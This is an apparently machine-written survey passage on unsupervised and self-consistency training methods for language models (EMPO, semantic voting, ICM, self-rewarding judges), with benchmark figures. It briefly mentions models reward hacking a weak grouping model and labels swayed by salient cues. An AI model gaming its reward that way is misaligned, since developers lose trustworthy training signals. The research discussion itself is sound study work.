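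With eight responses, universal self-consistency almost matched an ordinary vote on GSM8K (90.2% against 90.4% for PaLM 2-L, a Google model) without a program to extract the answers. An ordinary vote is impossible on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model gives truthful answers, but universal self-consistency raised PaLM 2-L's share of truthful answers there from 62.1% to 67.7%. On mathematics problems, the model's choice agreed with the majority vote more often than it was correct, which suggests that consistency is easier to judge than correctness.

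But language models are unreliable at counting votes. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues gave the model 16 responses, perhaps because the prompt became too long. Later tests found modest gains. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, a small Llama model chose among five responses on seven reasoning benchmarks. Its choices beat random ones by about one point when two GPT-4o models had written the responses, and by five points when it had written them itself.

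### Rewarding the largest group

Entropy minimized policy optimization (EMPO) sorts the responses into groups by meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. A small language model compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. If it judges two answers equivalent, the new response joins that group, and otherwise it starts a new one. The reward for response $i$ is its group's share of the $G$ samples:

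$$r_i = \frac{|c(y_i)|}{G}$$

where $|c(y_i)|$ is the number of responses in its group.

Suppose eight answers fall into groups of five, two and one. EMPO gives each answer in these groups a reward of 0.625, 0.25 or 0.125 respectively, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. With TTRL's all-or-nothing reward, the three answers outside the largest group would all get −1.29, so EMPO penalizes the second most common meaning a little less. Like ConSelf, EMPO also skips questions on which the answers agree too much or too little. It has no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

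Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics and economics, then tested them on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Five worked examples in the prompt, no training | EMPO | GRPO with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
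| 7 billion | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

EMPO comes close to training with gold labels, but prompting alone can achieve much of the same gain. Showing the smallest model five worked examples helped slightly more than EMPO did. The untrained models probably often failed to give a usable answer, and EMPO may have taught them mainly to give one. That explanation is less convincing for the largest model, which scored more than seven points higher with EMPO than with the worked examples.

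The results also depend on the model that does the grouping. When Zhang and colleagues used DeBERTa, a model with 300 million parameters, poor grouping led to frequent reward hacking. They replaced it with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to compare answers. This model only has to determine whether two answers are the same, not which one is right, but it learned to do that from supervised training.

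### Semantic voting, step by step

EMPO makes a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers. Semantic voting uses degrees of similarity instead. The model writes 64 responses, and an embedding model called SimCSE converts each into a list of numbers, or vector, $e$. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(y_i, y_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|}$$

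It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

For a small example, suppose a model translates the German sentence "Die Brücke ist heute gesperrt" (the bridge is closed today) five times. One response ignores the task and asks, "What would you like to know about bridges?" Its similarity to the others is only about 0.4. A clustering algorithm finds the largest group of similar responses and discards the rest, so this one drops out. Four responses remain, with these invented similarities:

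| Response | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The bridge is closed today. | – | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| B: Today the bridge is closed. | 0.97 | – | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| C: They have shut the bridge for today. | 0.85 | 0.84 | – | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| D: The bridge is being built today. | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | 0.57 |

A response's score is the sum of its similarities to the others, divided by the size of the group. For A, this is $(0.97 + 0.85 + 0.78)/4 = 0.65$. Semantic voting takes the highest-scoring response, A, as preferred and the lowest-scoring, D, as rejected, and trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Unlike ScPO, it doesn't give less weight to pairs with a small margin.

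Without the clustering step, the off-topic question would have had the lowest score and become the rejected response. The pair would then have taught the model to stay on topic, which is useful for a weak model, but not how to translate "gesperrt".

Translation researchers had already used nearly the same procedure. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ranked sampled translations by their average similarity to the other samples and trained the model on the best and worst. Similarity was measured with BLEURT, a trained metric that normally compares a translation with a human reference. On Chinese news, training raised the model's BLEURT score from 60.3 to 63.9, slightly above the 63.4 that the original model reached by choosing among 32 samples.

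Their experiments also show that agreement can become a worse guide to quality during training. When they set the penalty for drifting, $\beta$, to 0.1, BLEURT rose to 64.5, but BLEU, which counts the words and phrases shared with a reference translation, fell from 16.4 to 9.9. Yang and colleagues noticed that the outputs became repetitive. With $\beta$ at 0.7, BLEURT still reached 63.3 and BLEU didn't fall, so a developer who looked only at BLEURT, the metric used for the vote, would have chosen the worse model.

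### Tests on six models

*Semantic Voting* reports tests on three Qwen and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models translated text from four languages into English and summarized news stories and medical abstracts. The researchers compared semantic voting with self-judging, in which the model scored its own responses on a five-point scale, and with entropy minimization, which favors the responses the model is most confident in. All three methods trained the models on preference pairs.

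The selected results below use BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for summaries. Both metrics measure overlap with a reference text, and higher scores are better.

| Model and task | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimization | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, German | 16.42 | 18.34 | 7.32 | 20.19 |
| Llama-8B, German | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |
| Llama-8B, French | 24.32 | 11.46 | 22.35 | 24.74 |
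| Llama-3B, Russian | 3.63 | 1.26 | 11.34 | 5.42 |
| Qwen-7B, news summaries | 16.44 | 7.49 | 17.65 | 20.69 |
| Llama-3B, news summaries | 7.23 | 0.18 | 20.69 | 9.18 |
| Llama-8B, news summaries | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |

The main advantage of semantic voting is that it rarely makes a model worse. Each task had two quality measures, giving 66 scores across all the models that could do the tasks. Semantic voting improved 64 of them, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.1. The other two methods sometimes ruined the model. For example, entropy minimization reduced the BLEU score of Llama-8B's German translations to zero. But the gains from semantic voting were often small. For Llama-8B, which was the best of the six models at translation at the start, they were at most 0.6 BLEU points.

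Entropy minimization was clearly better than semantic voting for Llama-3B. Its BLEU score on Russian was 11.34, against 5.42 for semantic voting, and it also scored higher in the other three languages. This may be because Llama-3B started out so weak. If most of its 64 translations are bad, the one closest to all the others is probably bad too.

The better method can also depend on the metric. For Llama-8B's news summaries, entropy minimization scored higher on ROUGE-L, but semantic voting scored higher on BLEURT (45.53 against 44.78).

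Further experiments in *Semantic Voting* suggest that the votes contain real information. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, training nearly always made the models worse. If training on any preference pairs helped, regardless of which response was preferred, that would not explain this result. Pairing a response from the largest cluster with one from the smallest, without using the similarity scores, worked much less well than the full method.

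The choice of embedding model mattered little for Qwen-1.5B but a lot for Llama-1B, whose responses were more scattered. Llama-1B's average BLEU score rose from 3.60 to 5.13 with SimCSE but fell to 3.54 with DeBERTa-v3. With either embedding model, building the pairs took between 0.1% and 5% as long as self-judging or entropy minimization.

The researchers also used the similarity scores directly as GRPO rewards. On the four translation tasks, this did about as well as EMPO on average but varied more from run to run. They suggest that small differences in similarity are mostly noise, which EMPO ignores because it gives every response in a group the same reward.

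### Agreement in representation space

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) tested the idea behind semantic voting without any training. It proposes that good responses gather in one region of the embedding space, while bad ones are scattered around it. The method clusters the embeddings and selects the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

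On 500 MATH problems, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 52.8% for a random response to 63.9% with 256 samples. Choosing the response farthest from the centre of all the samples lowered it to 30.0%. For a Qwen model that already solved 84.5% of the problems, the response nearest that overall centre was right 85.3% of the time and the farthest one 74.7%. Distance from the centre was therefore stronger evidence of a bad response than closeness was of a good one, much as disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement.

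The benefit almost disappears on summaries. With 256 samples, the gain over a random choice was 0.8 ROUGE-1 points for the small Llama model, 0.4 for the small Qwen model, and zero for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with the reference. Universal self-consistency scored below a random choice for both small models. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that a model's summaries are already similar to one another, and that ROUGE may not reward good paraphrases.

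General requests are harder again. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each of 805 varied instructions and picked one by average similarity to the rest. They measured how often it beat an answer from GPT-4, and compared this win rate with that of greedy decoding, averaged over five Llama models:

| How the responses are compared | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | −1.4 |
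| Shared words (ROUGE) | +1.3 |
| Similarity of individual words in context (BERTScore) | +1.5 |
| A trained judge that treats the other responses as references | +3.6 |

Even counting shared words worked better than comparing embeddings. Wu and colleagues think embedding models learn to detect broad differences between texts but miss finer ones between responses to the same prompt. The best results came from using a separate judge model trained to evaluate text, so that improvement did not come only from the model's agreement with itself.

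### Four hard cases

The argument for voting assumes that software can recognise matching answers, that correct answers match each other while wrong ones vary, and that the most common answer is usually right. At least one of these assumptions fails in each of the following cases.

Suppose response D in the bridge example had been "The bridge is not closed today." The word "not" reverses the meaning but may barely change the embedding. With similarities of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.80 to A, B and C, D would score 0.66. C, a correct translation in unusual words, would score 0.62 and become the rejected response. Training would then make C less likely and would not penalize D, which is wrong.

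These similarities are realistic. *SNCSE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared sentences with their negations using SimCSE, the embedding model used in semantic voting. The similarities clustered around 0.93, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated sentences. Newer models have the same weakness. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with a version that added "not". Eight of nine embedding models rated the negated version as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equal.

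The assumption that software can tell whether two answers mean the same thing fails here, but this can be partly fixed. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models on examples of negation and hedging, and Cao gives more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation. EMPO's comparison model processes both answers together, which should also make a single "not" easier to detect.

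Comparing meanings more accurately does not help when the model's wrong answers agree with each other and outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a model is asked twelve times why summers are warmer than winters, and nine explanations say that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer, while three correctly mention the tilt of its axis. Even if EMPO groups these perfectly, it will give the wrong explanation a reward of 0.75 and the right one 0.25. Semantic voting may be worse, because its clustering step could discard the three correct explanations before the vote, and both responses in the training pair would then be wrong.

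The improvement on TruthfulQA suggests that this isn't the usual situation, at least for the models Chen and colleagues tested. *Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to avoid false majorities by taking the harmonic mean of an answer's scores from two sets of votes, so that the answer needs support in both. But the same model supplies all the votes, so a misconception that it produces consistently could win both times.

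A long argument can reach the right conclusion through a faulty step. Most explanations of why a heavy ball and a light ball fall together in a vacuum will end with the statement that they land at the same time. Some give the false reason that gravity pulls equally hard on both. It pulls harder on the heavy ball, but that ball is also harder to accelerate. EMPO compares only the marked final answers, so it gives the sound and the faulty explanation the same reward. The reader wanted the explanation, so the comparison again treats two different answers as the same. Zhang and colleagues avoided the most obvious cases by removing every training question that contained the word "prove" or "proof".

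Comparing the whole text doesn't solve this. One false sentence barely changes the embedding of a long explanation, while differences in style and order can change it a lot. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' MATH experiment, the Llama model reached 63.9% when they compared whole responses, 69.2% when they compared only the embeddings of the final answers, and 71.9% with an ordinary majority vote. If most of the explanations contain the same false step, even a perfect comparison would favour that step, as happened with the seasons.

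A bland summary is a different kind of problem because it may contain no errors. Suppose four summaries of a news story each report the main event and a different extra detail, while a fifth reports only the main event. In a simple model, each fact is a unit vector perpendicular to the others, and a summary's embedding is the sum of its facts. The bland summary then has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ to each detailed one, while any two detailed summaries have a similarity of only 0.5 because they share one of their two facts. On average, the bland summary scores 0.71 and each detailed one scores $(0.71 + 3 \times 0.5)/4 = 0.55$. Semantic voting would therefore prefer the least informative summary and reject one of the detailed ones.

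Good free-form answers share a core and differ in what they add, so the answer at the centre of the group contains only the core. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this when they changed one word of their instructions to ask the model for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. ROUGE-1 rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television episodes. But choosing the most detailed answer is no more reliable in general. When Wu and colleagues picked the longest response to each instruction, the win rate fell by 3.5 points.

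Scoring responses with a second model instead of the model's own votes may not help with blandness either. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) consider self-generated signals poorly suited to open-ended instructions, and reward a response for being probable under a second model. The second model doesn't necessarily share the first one's mistakes, which could help with the question about the seasons. But the most probable summary of the news story could easily be the bland one.

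## Choosing preference labels that fit together

The methods so far reward a response for resembling the model's other responses, so they work poorly when good responses differ. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for agreement among judgments instead. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) take a large set of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and search for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. They then train a model on these pseudo-labels. ICM doesn't require checking whether two texts match, so it can label claims about which of two stories is better even when the stories have nothing in common.

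### Scoring a set of labels

ICM uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training on feedback. To measure how well a label fits, a program puts all the other claims and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the base model gives to the label in question. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the mutual predictability of the labelled set $D$:

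$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is the rest of the set. ICM also counts contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, using simple rules that the developer supplies. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be correct if their final answers differ, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The full score is

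$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

with $\alpha$ usually set to 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that honesty is more harmless than lying, another is that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests that check it, and the other two are the reverse of these. The probabilities below are invented:

| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the rest | Contradictory pairs | Score |
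|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.95 | 0 | −10.3 |
| Lying and hacking are more harmless | 0.70 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Honesty and hacking are more harmless | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All four claims | 0.98 | 2 | −8.0 |

The first score is $50 \times 4 \times \log 0.95$. The last row is absurd but has the best score, because a model shown several claims marked true tends to assign a high probability to the next one being true. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the row's two contradictions subtract only four points. ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly during the search. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on Alpaca, a set of paired responses to user requests, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

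### The search

Nobody can check every combination, since 2,000 claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings. ICM starts by giving random labels to eight claims and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the base model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to label the two claims and use the one with the best score.
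4. Keep the change if it raises $U(D)$. If it lowers the score by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The number $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search, which makes the search more selective. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the label has no effect on the others. Adding it changes the score by $50 \log 0.9 = -5.3$. ICM would keep the label 59% of the time at the start, but less than 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. By then, a new label has to make the existing ones more predictable to have a good chance of being kept. Wen and colleagues reduce $\alpha$ to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

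The search can also return to a claim and change its label, which makes it fairly robust to wrong initial labels. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

### How little logic constrains a preference

Suppose a model compares three stories, A, B and C, in pairs. Each of the three pairs has two possible verdicts, which gives eight combinations. Six of them rank the stories consistently from best to worst. The other two are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse), and these are the only combinations that logic excludes.

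Ten stories form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to label which story in each pair is better. Only 3.6 million of these are consistent rankings, but they include the exact reverse of every ranking, so logical checks alone cannot distinguish the best story from the worst.

Consistency constrains the labels even less in the Alpaca data. Each request has only two responses, so preferences cannot form a circle, and the only rule is that the two opposite claims about a pair can't both be true. For 1,000 pairs, $2^{1000}$ labellings satisfy this rule. Consistency is much more restrictive in mathematics. If ten solutions to a problem have ten different final answers, at most one is correct, so only 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings remain.

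Mutual predictability may not distinguish a ranking from its reverse either. A model that learned perfectly from the examples in its prompt would predict reversed labels just as well as the original ones. In the table, the labelling that favours lying scores worse than its reverse only because I assumed the model would predict labels favouring lying less well, even after seeing examples of them.

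Wen and colleagues make the same assumption in their example. The choice between the two directions has to come from what the model learned in pretraining.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of this. They define coherence as the log probability of all the labels together, which one can build up one label at a time:

$$\log P(y_1 \mid x_1) + \log P(y_2 \mid x_2, x_1, y_1) + \dots$$

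The model predicts the first label with no others in the prompt, so its initial opinion directly affects the joint probability of the labels. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that honesty is more harmless than lying and, given that label, a 95% chance that correct code is more harmless than hacking. The two labels then have a joint probability of 0.86. The opposite labels get 10% and then 70%, for a joint probability of 0.07. ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have debated a similar approach called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and judgments until they fit together. Some worry that beliefs which all support each other are circular.

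Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of methods, the prior that most closely matches the process that produced the true labels gives the best worst-case guarantee. In practice, a pretrained model is the closest match available. The theorem covers learning from some gold labels and unlabelled questions, while the case with no gold labels rests partly on a conjecture. In both cases, coherence helps only to the extent that the model's prior is right about the task.

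Wen and colleagues built a task on which the prior does not help. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and treated that one as better. The model had to pick the better poem without knowing this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing.

### Results on three kinds of claim

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on proposed solutions to GSM8K problems, on answers to TruthfulQA questions and on the Alpaca pairs. They trained Llama models on between 2,048 and 2,560 claims per task. The figures are the percentage of test claims that the trained models classified correctly:

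| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| One human rater per pair | – | – | 65.5 |
| Majority of ten GPT-4o labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

Training on ICM's labels comes within about a point of training on gold labels on the first two tasks and beats training on human labels on the third, Alpaca. But Alpaca has no answer key. Its test labels are the majority verdicts of four people, whereas each human training label came from one person. The model trained on ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority verdict better than the model trained on individual raters' labels did, which is a weaker result than judging responses better than people can.

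Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant. In an early version of the paper, an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human labels. In a revised version, where the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels, the two assistants were about equal on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. With 5,000 training pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on high-quality human labels.

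### What simpler methods recover

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested parts of ICM separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. They measured how much of the gap between an untrained model and one given gold labels each part could close. Zero means no improvement and 100% means matching the gold labels. The ranges cover different datasets:

| Method | Labels used as examples in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
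|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated relabelling with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The fine-tuning figures in the first row come from labels that the model produced after seeing random examples, not from the random labels themselves.

Examples with random labels can still help a base model because they show it what the task is and what form the answer takes. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of prompting with gold labels. Random labels were less useful on GSM8K, where accuracy stopped at about 61%, compared with 68% for gold labels.

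Repeated relabelling closes some of the remaining gap. The model labels a batch of claims, and its labels become the examples for the next batch. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the gold-label result, but on GSM8K it took at least two rounds to improve much. Using only the most confident labels as examples made little difference after several rounds.

Enforcing consistency alone can work surprisingly well. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, though not on TruthfulQA. For an Alpaca pair, removing contradictions means asking the model about both opposite claims and marking the one with the higher score as true. This comparison cancels out a general tendency to answer "true".

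None of these methods searches for the most mutually predictable labels, although relabelling probably increases predictability indirectly. ICM's results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that its elaborate search is necessary.

The simple methods also fell further behind gold labels on larger training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by roughly ten points. Most of the unsupervised methods didn't improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. This is probably because additional gold labels provide new information, while the model's own labels mostly reinforce its existing judgments. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

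They also found that the TruthfulQA result depends on information leaked from the gold labels. The consistency rule requires two answers to a question to get the same label if their gold labels match, and different labels if they don't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all appear, with the same gold label, as answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's government. If the model labels Rome wrong, the rule requires it to label the other three wrong too. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fully unsupervised result.

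ICM was also hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code with settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 claims. They would have needed gold labels to find the peak and stop there. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because each step recalculates the probability of every existing label. Labelling $n$ claims takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search took hours to label 256 claims on four high-end processors. Repeated relabelling took about 40 minutes to label 1,000.

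### Coherent mistakes and random ones

The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that models learn more from coherent labels than from equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues found this on their own benchmarks. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested it on opinions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng used ICM to label claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'", put the labelled claims into a prompt, and asked the model about other survey questions.

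On a survey covering 13 countries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right 63.9% of the time without examples, 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with gold labels. To isolate the effect of coherence, Mahbub and colleagues changed ICM's labels at random while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. They describe the resulting drop in the model's accuracy as roughly eight points, but their detailed results for this survey show a drop of just under five. Accuracy also fell for nearly every other model and dataset they tried.

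This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors that follow a rule do more damage than random ones. The results may differ because their rule was based on length, whereas ICM's mistakes probably follow a concept close to the intended one. If that concept were further from the intended one, coherence could make the mistakes spread more effectively.

The gains also depended on the country. ICM did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each of these countries, Mahbub and colleagues then supplied gold labels for the four questions on which ICM was least certain and ran the search again. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the questions at random. These gains are large for four labels, but the researchers had picked the three countries for their poor results.

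Even here, each claim has a right answer, since a survey can establish what most Brazilians think about a question. A survey can't establish which of two stories is better.

### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to short moral claims. The first test used 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgments by crowdworkers, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. Three of the models did slightly better when fine-tuned on ICM's labels than on human ones.

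Results on ETHICS, a benchmark organised by moral framework, were less even. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The utilitarian questions are also the only ones of the four types that ask the model to compare two things, which makes them the closest to preference data. For example, one asks whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles, or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. Logic constrains the answers to these questions as little as it constrains preference labels.

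Another test combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "women have the right to equal pay". A model made an error if it failed to affirm a right for a group. The average error rate was 12.0% for base models, 9.9% for chat models and 4.1% for ICM. This benchmark may suit ICM unusually well because the correct label for a given right is the same for every group, which makes the correct labelling easy to predict.

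These results show that base models can reproduce many widely shared moral judgments without labels. They provide less evidence about disputed ones. The ETHICS dataset came from English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded ambiguous cases. They would probably have discarded a question like whether to tell a friend about her partner's affair.

### When something else is more salient than the truth

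Shrivastava and colleagues warned that all their datasets favoured unsupervised methods, and announced harder tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues reported these in February 2026, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested repeated relabelling, as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, and probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates true from false. They did not run ICM itself, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

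Canavan and colleagues first added misleading features to the data. In one version of GSM8K, the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two answers, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten points for most methods. It usually fell by less than five points when they changed the punctuation of one answer, and by less than two when they changed its tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model.

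Naturally occurring features also skewed the labels. The researchers' prompt clearly asked whether each statement in a set of political statements was factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A preference dataset could have the same problem if length or politeness were more salient to the model than quality.

Unbalanced data were another difficulty. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, using training sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing would give 50%, and no method without labels exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier task, reached 87% with the larger of two models but only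 67% with the smaller.

The third test mixed mathematics with political claims that have no objective answer. Ideally, a method would score the political claims near the middle, indicating that it can't classify them as true or false, but the unsupervised methods were often about as confident on politics as on mathematics. Combining several methods, or adding labelled examples from easier tasks, helped in some tests but not reliably.

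*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that repeated relabelling ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels fit together very well, but so would labels that marked all the conservative answers as correct. A developer who looked only at coherence would have no reason to question either set.

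## Using a model's consistency as a judge

ICM assigns labels to a fixed set of claims, but many training methods need verdicts on responses the model has just written. The cheapest way to get these verdicts is to have the model judge its own responses. Like ICM, this doesn't need matching texts, but the training can only be as good as the verdicts, so several groups have tried to improve them by making the model a more consistent judge.

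### A model that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out the basic loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 good responses written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. For each new request, the model writes four responses, scores each one out of 5 three times, and takes the average. It scores them with a short rubric that adds a point for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

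Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the referee. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its scores ordering pairs of responses as human raters did 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second. This was the most promising result, because a model that gets better at judging as it gets better at writing could keep giving itself useful feedback. Most of its judging skill came from people, though. Yuan and colleagues had kept only scoring examples that matched human rankings, and adding these to the training data had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

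The average response also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favour long responses. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure for three rounds with a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. In that experiment, the model seems to have learned mainly to write longer responses.

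### Order effects and self-preference

Scores out of 5 are a crude way to judge responses. Many responses in Yuan and colleagues' data got a 4, and a differently worded scale cut the untrained judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 26.6%. Asking the judge which of two responses is better avoids these problems, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first. A presentation flip is a change of verdict when the two responses swap order.

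Language models used as judges often change their preference when the order of the two answers is reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that this happened in 76.2% of comparisons for Llama-3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Choosing at random would give inconsistent verdicts on half of the pairs, so at 76.2% an answer's position often decides the outcome. Stronger models can have the same problem with long texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

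Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal an order effect, because a judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdict every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 judge models and found that those with high agreement between repeated runs often had a severe order effect.

Much of judges' apparent preference for their own writing may come from uncertainty about which answer is right. A model that answers a problem wrongly may later vote for that answer over a correct one because it favours its own work, or because it can't tell which is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Only the additional votes for the judge's own answer counted as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty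 explained 89.6% of the effect that earlier methods had measured.

The rest varies widely between models. On a set of everyday requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior responses an average vote of 49.8% but gave other models' inferior responses slightly more. Gemma 2 9B gave its own 43.5%, 22.9 points more than it gave other models'.

In a self-rewarding loop, the model writes all the candidate responses, so a preference for its own work can't favour one author over another, but it could still favour the responses most typical of the model's style. The uncertainty that Roytburg and colleagues found may matter more, because it makes verdicts least reliable on the requests the model handles badly, where it has most to learn.

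### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second judge. Its stated verdict is the one it gives when asked which response is better. It also has an implicit preference, which one can calculate from how much training has changed the probability of each response. If $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log probability of response $y$ relative to the reference model, the model implicitly prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

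$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)]\big)$$

This is the quantity inside the logarithm of the DPO loss. Suppose training has raised the log probability of one piece of advice by 12 and that of another by 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference is 1, and the model implicitly prefers the first with probability 0.73, though it might still choose the second when asked.

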